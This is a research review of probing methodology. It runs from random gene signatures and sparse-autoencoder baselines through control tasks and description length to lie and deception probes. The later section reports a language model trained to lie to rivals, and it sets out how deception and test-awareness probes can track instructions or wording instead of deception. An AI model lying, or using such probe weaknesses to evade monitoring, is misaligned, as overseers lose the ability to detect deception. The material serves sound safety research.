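When information is spread very widely across features, even features picked at random will predict. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, examined a common argument in cancer research. Researchers identify a set of genes, called a signature, that reflects some process in animals or cell cultures. They show that the signature predicts how long patients survive, and conclude that the process matters in human cancer.

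Venet and colleagues tested three gene signatures that have no plausible connection with cancer. One reflects how laughter after a meal affects blood cells, another where on the body certain skin cells are located, and the third how social defeat affects the brains of mice. All three significantly predicted survival in 295 breast cancer patients. The researchers then tested 1,890 signatures from a database covering many fields of biomedicine, and 67% predicted survival at the 5% significance level. When they replaced each signature with the same number of randomly chosen genes, 77% did.

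They also compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random signatures of the same size. Twenty-eight of the 47 did not predict significantly better than the random ones, and 11 did worse than the median random signature. Large signatures were especially unreliable as evidence, since more than 90% of random signatures with over 100 genes were significant predictors.

The cause was cell division, which changes the activity of thousands of genes and is faster in more dangerous tumours. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from the 131 genes whose activity in healthy tissue most closely tracked that of PCNA, a standard marker of cell division. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated significantly with this index. Adjusting the data for the index removed most of the signatures' ability to predict survival, while adjusting for a version of the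 index shuffled among patients did not. Other researchers had tried to rule out cell division by deleting known cell-division genes from their signatures, but too many of the remaining genes also reflected it. Venet and colleagues stress that the adjustment doesn't show that cell division drives the disease, and they don't object to doctors using a signature that predicts accurately.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* raises several objections. The three unrelated signatures had fairly weak effects, with hazard ratios of 2.4, 1.9 and 1.8, compared with a median of 3.8 for the published signatures (a ratio of 2 means that one group of patients dies at twice the rate of the other). Venet and colleagues also accepted a signature whether high activity went with better or worse survival, which makes the test easier to pass. These are fair points.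 The paper also argues that a random signature that works in one group of patients will fail in others, and that the three unrelated signatures were tested on only one. But when Venet and colleagues repeated the broader comparison on a second group, 45% to 52% of the database signatures still predicted outcomes, and only about 30% of the published breast cancer signatures beat the best 5% of random ones.

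In the same paper, a computer search produced signatures that had hazard ratios above 20 in one group of patients but were completely uninformative in others. Like the useless latent with an AUC of 0.68, these signatures reflected chance patterns, in this case in the first group, so testing them on fresh data would have exposed them. Such a test would not have exposed the random signatures that Venet and colleagues studied, because they picked up a real process that was also present in new patients.

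Detecting the second kind requires comparing the chosen set with random sets of the same size. *Expression Profiling of Mitochondrial Voltage-Dependent Anion Channel-1 Associated Genes Predicts Recurrence-Free Survival* compares a set of genes linked to one mitochondrial protein with 1,000 random sets. The result was convincing for lung cancer (p = 0.001) and only just significant for breast cancer (p = 0.038) and colon cancer (p = 0.035). *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* replies to Venet and colleagues that most random signatures are not significant in this kind of comparison. That is true almost by definition, since only about one random signature in 20 can be among the best 5%. The paper also claims that the published signatures do better than random ones, which does conflict with the earlier result.

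### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies the same kind of baseline to language models. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each latent is on an input, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction. Adding up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activity, approximately reproduces the model's representation. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs, and alongside them three kinds with random parts:

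- a frozen decoder, in which each latent keeps a random direction and only the encoder learns;
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction can move a little but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle);
- a frozen encoder, in which the input pattern that each latent responds to stays random, while its threshold and its direction in the decoder are learned.

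If high scores required meaningful latents, the ordinary SAEs should have won easily. These are the results for one common type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which had 73,728 latents:

| Measure | Fully trained | Best version with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (accuracy of a probe on the single best latent) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Interpretability (how well a description of a latent predicts when it is active) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
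| Causal editing (changing one fact in the model's output while leaving others alone) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The best version differs between measures, so taking the best score on each makes the random parts look somewhat better than any single version was. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 and 0.73. Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is also an exaggeration, because the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 sparse probing comparisons across two models, three layers and two types of SAE.

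But the advantage is small compared with what the random versions achieve. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50 on these probing tasks, so the ordinary SAE beats guessing by 0.22 and the frozen decoder beats it by 0.19. Across the six combinations of layer and SAE type, the best random version achieved between 75% and 99% of the ordinary SAE's margin over guessing. A probing accuracy of 0.70 is therefore weak evidence that training has found a latent for the concept.

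The frozen encoder is the cleanest test because a probe reads the latents' activity, and here the patterns that activate the latents are random. Its accuracy at layer 12 was 0.64, and its margin was about 60% of the ordinary SAE's. The frozen decoder's higher score is partly due to its trained encoder.

The researchers attribute the high probing scores to chance matches in a large pool. A representation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, and among 73,728 random directions in that space, the closest to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Suppose two classes of text are 5 standard deviations apart along the direction that represents a concept, and the noise is equal in all directions. Along the closest random direction, they are then about 0.45 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of about 0.62. New texts will give about 0.62 again, because the chance is in the choice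 of directions, and this direction does lean towards the concept. Only a comparison with other random directions shows how little the score means. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true numbers will differ, but the principle is the same.

The researchers also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each example by adding up about 20 of them. Then they trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, and counted how many true directions each SAE recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered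 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other types recovered three of the 3,200.

TopK's success shows that recovery is possible, at least in a simple setting, but TopK lost its advantage on real language models, where versions with random parts again did nearly as well. The artificial directions also occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

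### Stability selection

Some statistical methods try to control how many useless features they select. Stability selection repeats the search on many random halves of the data and keeps the features selected in a large enough share of the runs, say at least 75%. A feature selected by luck on one half usually won't be selected on others.

Under fairly strong assumptions, the method also limits the expected number of useless features that it keeps. If each run selects q features on average from a pool of p, and the cut-off is a share π of the runs, the limit is

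q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With 131,072 latents, 100 selected per run and a cut-off of 75%, the limit is about 0.15 useless latents. The limit assumes that all useless features are equally likely to be selected, and that the search finds informative features at least as well as random choice would.

Interchangeable features can also miss the 75% cut-off. If two near-copies each win in about half of the runs, neither reaches it, even though one or the other wins every time. Researchers can reduce this problem by first grouping similar latents and then counting how often any member of the group wins.

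A stable choice can also be a bad one. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* reports that two methods chose genes more consistently than random selection did, but the genes they chose gave less accurate predictions. Both methods favoured genes with low activity and a few extreme values, whatever the labels were. The full-stop latent would probably also be chosen in nearly every random half of the human-or-AI data.

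### Knockoffs

The knockoff method gives every feature a fake competitor. Swapping any feature with its fake must leave the joint distribution of all the features, real and fake, unchanged, so the fakes have the same correlations with one another as the originals do. The fakes must also contain no information about the label beyond what the real features contain, which is easy to ensure by making them without using the labels.

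The researcher then fits one model to the real and fake features together. Each feature gets a score W, the absolute weight of the real feature minus the absolute weight of its fake. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. The method selects all features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

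(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

If 100 features score above t and nine score below −t, the ratio is (9 + 1)/100, just low enough for q = 0.1. The procedure guarantees that the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless features among those selected, is at most q. This rate is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so a particular selection can contain a larger share.

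Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-70M. The task was to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, using 4,096 examples. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activity and set q at 0.1. Choosing latents by activity doesn't use the labels, so it causes no leak. The method selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents can have had a negative score at least as large in magnitude as the threshold for selection.

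The guarantee depends on how closely the fakes resemble the real features. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a normal distribution, but latents are never negative and many are usually zero. One of the ten highest-scoring latents was active on only 5% of the sentences. Fakes can match the real latents' averages and correlations but still have a different distribution, and then the 10% limit is only approximate. The study also used a single random set of fakes, and another set would probably give a somewhat different selection. The reported accuracy of 77.4% is on training data, so it doesn't show how well the latents would predict the sentiment of new sentences.

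Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because knockoffs limit how many useless features are selected but can still miss many informative ones. A knockoff test checks whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, so two near-copies can both fail even if each predicts the label well alone. Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative scores as misleading, but the method uses negative scores to estimate how many features score well by chance.

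Even with perfect fakes, the method shows only that a selected latent helps predict the label in data like these, so the full-stop latent could pass. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method doesn't explain what the selected latents represent, and that their association with the label doesn't show that they are causally important in the model.

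## How much of the score comes from the probe

Even after researchers have ruled out chance, a high score may come from the probe and not from the representation. For example, a probe may be trained to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Most English words almost always have the same part of speech. So if the representation identifies the word, the probe can memorise a list ("table" is a noun, "eat" is a verb) and score well, even if the model has computed nothing about parts of speech. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't reveal this, because they contain mostly the same words.

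The problem is general. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in the input.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's solution was to give the same kind of probe a second task that it should be able to solve only by memorising, which they call a control task. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 possible tags, it works like this:

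1. List every distinct word in the data.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with common tags more likely than rare ones, as in the real data. "Table" might become an adverb.
3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, in any sentence.
4. Train a new probe on the same representations to predict the random tags.
5. Measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

In the control task, every occurrence of a word needs the same tag, because otherwise there would be nothing to learn and every probe would fail. The best possible accuracy on this task is the share of held-out words that also appear in the training data, plus some correct guesses by chance on the rest. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

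Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, an early language model that represents each word by 1,024 numbers per layer. A linear probe, the simplest kind, uses one weighted sum per tag, or about 46,000 weights in all. A multilayer probe first passes the numbers through a hidden layer of units that can combine them in more complicated ways. With 1,000 hidden units, it has more than a million weights. These are the results for ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings:

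| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, far fewer units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The two larger probes in this comparison have about the same accuracy as the linear one. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo has computed. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but here it lowered the large probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

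Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. Hewitt and Liang also tried a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe scored 89.0% and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, but the probe with a hidden layer did even better on the control task, at 93.0%. They suggest that some information about sentence structure is present in a form that the simplest probe can't extract. Choosing the most selective probe could therefore mean missing that information.

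Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). An untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings had a selectivity of only 20.6, but its accuracy was 96.3%, so close to the second layer's that a reader comparing accuracy alone might conclude that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer and the untrained network, so probes there can rely more on memorised words.

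Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Most sentences, unlike words, do not recur. In the human-or-AI task, for example, a probe could not use the random label of one text to predict the label of another, so every probe would score about 50% on held-out texts and the control would not distinguish between them.

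### What "encoded" can mean

A more basic objection is that the question has no clear meaning. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that if "encoding" means containing information, a probe learning a task is no different from a representation encoding it.

Let S be a sentence, T the label of one of its words, and R the representations that a model computes from the sentence. I(T;S) is the mutual information between the label and the sentence, or how much the sentence reveals about the label. Processing data can't add information, so

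I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).

If no two sentences give exactly the same representations, someone could in principle recover the sentence S from its representations R, so R holds exactly as much information about parts of speech as S does. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption mild because there are far more possible lists of real numbers than sentences. But a copy of the sentence in a reversible cipher also holds the same information, so this equality isn't evidence that a language model has learned grammar.

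On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. A probe's performance gives a lower limit on the information in the representation:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything, and H_q(T|R) is the average number of bits the probe still needs to identify the label. A better probe needs fewer bits and gives a tighter limit. But a perfect probe would measure only how much information a sentence carries about its words' parts of speech, which is a property of the language and would be the same for every model that loses no information.

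Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalise memorising, since learning words is part of learning a language. They dispute one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, in which the probe with a hidden layer mistagged words like "Systems" in company names as plural proper nouns more often than the linear probe did. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the larger probe was combining two clues, the final "s" and the fact that the word was a name, which the model itself had not combined. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe was more accurate overall, so relying on the linear probe would mislead a researcher more often.

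Their own experiments show why this is incomplete. In eleven languages, they compared BERT, whose representation of a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In theory, BERT's representations can't hold less information than fastText's, because someone could identify the word from BERT's numbers and look up its fastText entry. But in six of the languages, powerful probes got no more information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText. In Turkish, uncertainty about the part of speech started at 3.03 bits and fell to 0.36 with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, so BERT appeared to hold 0.13 bits less information.

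Such a loss is possible because real probes learn from limited data, so each falls short of a perfect probe by some number of bits. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) explains that the error in the comparison is the difference between the two shortfalls. For Turkish, the BERT probe must have fallen short by at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe. Belinkov reports that the same paper found this kind of comparison, between a representation and a version without context, almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

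Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the useful question is how easily a probe can extract the information, and they leave it to others to define ease.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a way to measure ease at about the same time. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that assigns the correct label y probability p(y|x) given representation x, sending that label takes −log₂ p(y|x) bits. A label with probability close to 1 takes almost no bits, and one with probability one half takes one bit.

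Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total has to include the cost of getting one to him. One way is to send the probe's weights as well, and a probe that needs many precise weights is expensive to send. Another is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with no help from a probe, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

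L = t₁ log₂K − ∑ log₂ p(y|x),

where the sum covers all labels after the first block, and p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before.

Suppose there are 800 yes-or-no labels, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. With representation A, the pattern is clear enough that after 100 examples the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. The other 700 labels then take 0.074 bits each, for a total of about 152 bits. With representation B, the probability is 0.5 in the second block, 0.7 in the third and 0.95 only in the last, for a total of about 333 bits. The probe's accuracy after training is the same for both representations.

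Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's data and a probe with two large hidden layers. The lengths below are in thousands of bits, from the method that sends labels in blocks, and layer 0 is the word embeddings:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
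| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to send. The version of the measure that sends the probe's weights gave similar results. Its training method also removes hidden units the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units going into the probe's last two steps for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

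Description length also depended less than accuracy on the probe's setup. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes at layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the random tags than on the real tags for eight of the sizes, while description length was shorter for the real tags for all ten. Changing the random starting point of training changed which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter description length.

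The two methods can still lead to different conclusions. For parts of speech, ELMo's second layer has the higher selectivity, but the first has the shorter description length, so the real tags take fewer bits to send. The results differ because a layer also gains selectivity by making words hard to identify, which doesn't shorten the description length of the real tags. Description length is the better measure of how accessible a property is. But a short length doesn't show which property the probe has learned. If AI texts usually end in a full stop, a probe needs very few examples to learn that, and the labels will take few bits to send.

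### Random models as a control

Another common control is to keep the probe and replace the model with an untrained one. Voita and Titov did this by randomising all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings. Part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length rose from 192,000 bits to 294,000 (on a larger dataset than Hewitt and Liang's). The random-SAE baselines apply the same idea to the latents of sparse autoencoders.

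Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used a random model to test control tasks themselves. They studied GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, and compared ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. It adds a trained prefix to the input, made of up to 200 artificial tokens, and reads the answer from GPT-2's own prediction of the next token. They then repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The figures are accuracies in percent:

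| Method | Trained model, real tags | Trained model, random tags | Random model, real tags | Random model, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Accuracy on the control task's random tags depends on the representation as well as the probe. If it depended only on the probe, it should be about the same for both models, but it was lower with the random model than with the trained one, by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the multilayer probe and 67 for prompting. The two controls also give conflicting results for prompting, which has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model but learns the least from the random one.

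This refutes the claim that a control task measures the probe alone. It is a weaker objection to comparing two ordinary probes on the same representation, since both receive the same input. Hewitt and Liang themselves found that some layers make memorising easier than others. Prompting is a harder case, because the prefix works through all of the model's layers and can use the trained network to help it memorise. Prompting's failure on the random model is only limited evidence that the prefix learns little on its own when the model is trained, because random layers may simply prevent it from learning, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

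### Separating the ranking from the classifier

When researchers use a probe to select features, the quality of the probe can distort both which features they choose and how well those features score. A typical study trains a probe, ranks neurons by their importance to the probe, and then judges the ranking by how well the same probe does with only the top k neurons. If one method reaches 85% accuracy and another reaches 80%, the first may have found better neurons, or it may just have a better classifier.

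Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two by combining every ranking with every classifier. They used the 768 neurons in each of three layers of multilingual BERT, nine languages, and 13 grammatical attributes such as gender, number and tense. Not every language has every attribute, which left 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. They compared three rankings:

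- The linear ranking trains a linear classifier and puts the neurons with the largest weights first.
- The Gaussian ranking assumes that each neuron's values follow a normal distribution within each class, and adds whichever neuron most improves a classifier built on that assumption.
- Probeless, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced, trains no classifier. It ranks neurons by the difference in means between labels.

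They also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly worst neurons came first, and added a random ranking. They tested both the linear and the Gaussian classifier with all seven rankings, using up to 150 neurons.

In almost half of the 156 cases, every ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one, as expected. In the rest, the choice of classifier sometimes mattered more than the choice of neurons. In some, the Gaussian classifier, once it had enough neurons, was more accurate with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier was with its own best neurons. In others, the linear classifier did better with random or reversed rankings than the Gaussian classifier did with its best.

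Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian classifier's successes partly to memorisation. Once it had enough neurons, it was less selective than the linear classifier in all 156 cases. Its surprising wins included most of the part-of-speech cases, where many of the words belong to small fixed groups, such as pronouns and determiners, that are easy to memorise. It failed where few informative neurons had normally distributed values, and sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label.

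The rankings contained real information. With the same classifier, each ranking was generally better than a random one, and random was better than the reversed ranking. But a classifier's own ranking was not always the best one for it. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking when it had only a few neurons, and better with its own when it had many.

Antverg and Belinkov then changed the selected neurons to see whether the model used them. They shifted each neuron's value from its average for one label towards its average for another, and counted how often the model's predicted word changed only in the intended attribute, as when "makes" becomes "made". For Spanish gender at layer 2, this happened for 37% of words with 50 neurons from Probeless, 29% with 50 from the linear ranking, and 25% with 80 from the Gaussian ranking. Probeless did best in most of the English, Spanish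 and French cases, although it usually did worse than the other two at probing. The Gaussian ranking was generally the worst, although it was the best at probing with small sets. On another multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless, and the Gaussian ranking was again the worst.

Part of Probeless's advantage may come from the test, which shifts each neuron by an amount that depends on the difference between the neuron's averages. Probeless selects the neurons where that difference is largest, so it tends to change the model's activations more for the same number of neurons. Probeless's changes also caused more errors of other kinds. The linear ranking's advantage over the Gaussian one is better evidence that the neurons that give the best probing accuracy need not be the ones the model uses most, since neither method ranks neurons directly by that difference.

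### Surface-text baselines

A probe can also score well because the two classes of text differ in ways that are visible without running the model. The direct check is to train a classifier on simple properties of the text, such as length, punctuation and common strings of letters. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score isn't evidence that the model has computed anything relevant. The comparison with text alone in *Why2Speak* served this purpose.

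The check depends on what counts as a simple property. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the text holds all the information the representation does, so a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe. Even if a second large language model can tell from the text whether a film review is positive, the probed model may still represent sentiment.

Researchers testing for benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training, can avoid this difficulty by choosing at random which questions go into the training data. No text classifier, however powerful, can then do better than chance on held-out questions, so a probe that does better has found some trace of the training. Most real comparisons are not this well controlled. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes an earlier probe that reached an AUC of 0.70 on a dataset where the texts the model had seen were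 older than those it hadn't. Other researchers had shown that a classifier with no access to the model could also separate such texts well. On models that researchers had deliberately contaminated, with seen and unseen questions from the same benchmarks, the same probe's AUC was only 0.54 and 0.52.

Braun's method therefore requires two controls. The first adapts Hewitt and Liang's control, using random labels, and here mainly detects leaks between training and test data. The second is the strongest classifier Braun could build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. It combines the model's word embeddings averaged over the question, short strings of characters, counts such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that a second, uncontaminated model assigns to the text. The probe reads the model's activations at the end of the question, before the answer, because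 otherwise it might detect whether the model can answer correctly rather than whether it has seen the question.

If researchers subtract the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's and treat the difference as evidence of contamination, adding more surface features as a precaution can make false alarms more likely. Braun tested this method on simulated data with no contamination, using a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time. It gave one 3% of the time with 96 surface features and 99% of the time with 1,200. With 1,200 features and only a few hundred questions, the surface classifier was harder to fit and its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, so the probe looked better by comparison.

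Braun instead compares the probe's accuracy across layers. If accuracy is 60% on the word embeddings and 66% at a later layer, subtracting the same number from both leaves the 6-point difference unchanged. But surface differences can also become easier or harder to read in later layers. To estimate this effect, Braun takes questions the model should not have seen, splits them into two groups that differ on the surface, and measures how well a probe separates the groups at each layer. Braun then subtracts this pattern across layers from the original probe's.

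The correction worked in simulations but not on real models. Probe accuracy on these unseen questions varied by up to 29 points across layers, so some correction was necessary, but its size depended heavily on how the questions happened to be split. In four tests on deliberately contaminated models, this variation was 1.3 to 1.6 times the chance variation that the method used to judge significance. Allowing for the extra variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun reports no evidence of contamination even in the models known to be contaminated.

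## Features that track a correlate: the case of lie and deception probes

Braun had to allow for surface differences between the questions a model had seen in training and those it had not. These differences are correlates, meaning that they occur with the intended property in the data at hand but are not that property. The full stops in the AI texts were also a correlate, an accidental one. Researchers who study lying often create correlates themselves, because the easiest way to collect lies from a language model is to tell it to lie, and the instruction then accompanies the lies.

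Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 factual questions, telling it to be honest before half of them and to lie before the other half, and the model always obeys. The answers fall into two of four possible cells:

| | Told to be honest | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 500 | 0 |
| False answer | 0 | 500 |

A probe that detects false answers has an AUC of 1 on these data, and so does a probe that detects the instruction to lie. A held-out set of 200 examples will fall into the same two cells, so both probes will score 1 again. More data from the same source won't distinguish the probes, because the other two cells stay empty. On examples from those cells alone (true answers from a model told to lie, and false answers from a model told to be honest), the falsehood probe would still score 1 and the instruction probe would score 0.

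*The Truth Was Never Gone* calls complete agreement of this kind "perfect aliasing" and studies it in a game. The prompt contains a secret bit, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so the training data can't show which of the two a probe trained on ally conversations detects. With a rival, they are always opposites, so a probe with AUC *a* for the true bit has AUC 1 − *a* for the expected answer.

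One version of Gemma-2-9B was rewarded in training for lying to rivals, and afterwards it lied to them every time. On its conversations with rivals, the ally-trained probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit and 0.994 for the expected answer. Someone who thought of it as a truth probe might conclude from the first figure that the model had hidden or lost the truth. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same rival conversations, so the information was still there. However, these probes had about twice as many training examples and may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.

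Another experiment in the same study shows that probes with the same held-out score can behave very differently on other conversations. Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B, trained under different system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly. On one set of rival conversations, the first had an AUC of 0.080 for the true bit and the second had 0.986.

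### What a deception probe may detect

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, start from a definition on which an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false. Deception is broader, since a true statement can mislead by leaving something out. A probe trained on examples of either may instead detect something that often comes with them:

- falsehood, whatever the model believes or intends;
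- the instruction to lie;
- role-play, in which the model speaks as a character;
- style or uncertainty, since a model that is making something up may choose different words or be less sure of the next one.

These usually occur together in training data, but it is easy to think of cases that separate them:

| Case | False statement | Told to say it | Role-play | Attempt to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
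| An actor rehearses a false excuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model told to lie gives the right answer | No | No | No | Unclear |
| A sales assistant leaves out a known fault, unprompted | No | No | No | Yes |
| A model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |

### How researchers build and choose the probes

Much of this work builds on Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who described two probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Their instructed-pairs probe works like this:

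1. Take a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply after a prompt that tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and again after one that says "deceptive" instead of "honest".
3. Discard the last five tokens of the reply, so that what remains could still become a true or a false statement.
4. Record the activations at each remaining token of the reply, and train a linear classifier to tell which prompt came before it.
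5. To test a new reply, score its tokens and average the scores.

Every reply in these training data is the beginning of a true statement, so the probe can't be learning to detect falsehood. Both versions of a reply use the same words and differ only in the instruction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same design with 306 true facts and excludes the prompt's own tokens from training because they reveal the label. But the activations at later tokens also depend on the prompt (the method wouldn't work otherwise), so they still contain information about the instruction.

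The second probe is trained on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The probes reached AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on new tasks such as concealing insider trading. This is much better evidence than a held-out score on the original facts, because the prompts and replies are different. Still, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself.

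Researchers also usually choose a probe's layer by AUC. Von Klinski and colleagues wanted to use the earliest layer with the best AUC on held-out training data. For the instructed-pairs probe on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, that would have been layer 4. They chose layer 22 instead because it did best on a separate set of deceptive role-play, which is consistent with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' procedure. Layer 4 is so early that it may separate the examples mainly by the wording of the instruction. Choosing the layer on other data avoids this, but it also ties the probe to whatever correlates those data contain.

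### The wording of the instruction

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 instructed-pairs probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, prompts explained 71.0%.

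Probes built from the standard prompts had an average AUC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. The best single alternative, chosen on a small validation set, raised the average to 0.721. Using a different probe for each dataset, built from prompts that named particular kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment, raised it to 0.797.

The larger gain comes partly from the selection leak described earlier in this report, since Natarajan and colleagues ran all the probes on each dataset and reported the best score. They describe the result as an upper limit and tested it in two ways. First, the probe that scored best of 16 on half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Second, they made a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe was among the top three on eight of these datasets, compared with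 about three by chance, and it beat the standard probe on 12. So matching does help, though less reliably than one would conclude from the 0.108 alone.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent, because changing the intention named in the prompt matters much more than changing the facts. But a probe that detected the instruction's wording would also show this pattern. Their prompts varied both the kind of deception and how it was described, so the 70.6% figure doesn't separate their effects.

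*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) suggests that wording alone can greatly affect a probe. It studies probes for a different property, whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. These probes use the difference in average activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each and combined them into 36 pairs, without changing the task text. Directions from the same pair, computed on different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. Across four models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive depending on the pair, and differences between the models explained 0.8% of the variance in scores. Deception probes may depend less on wording, but a researcher cannot tell from one pair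 of prompts.

### Changing the style

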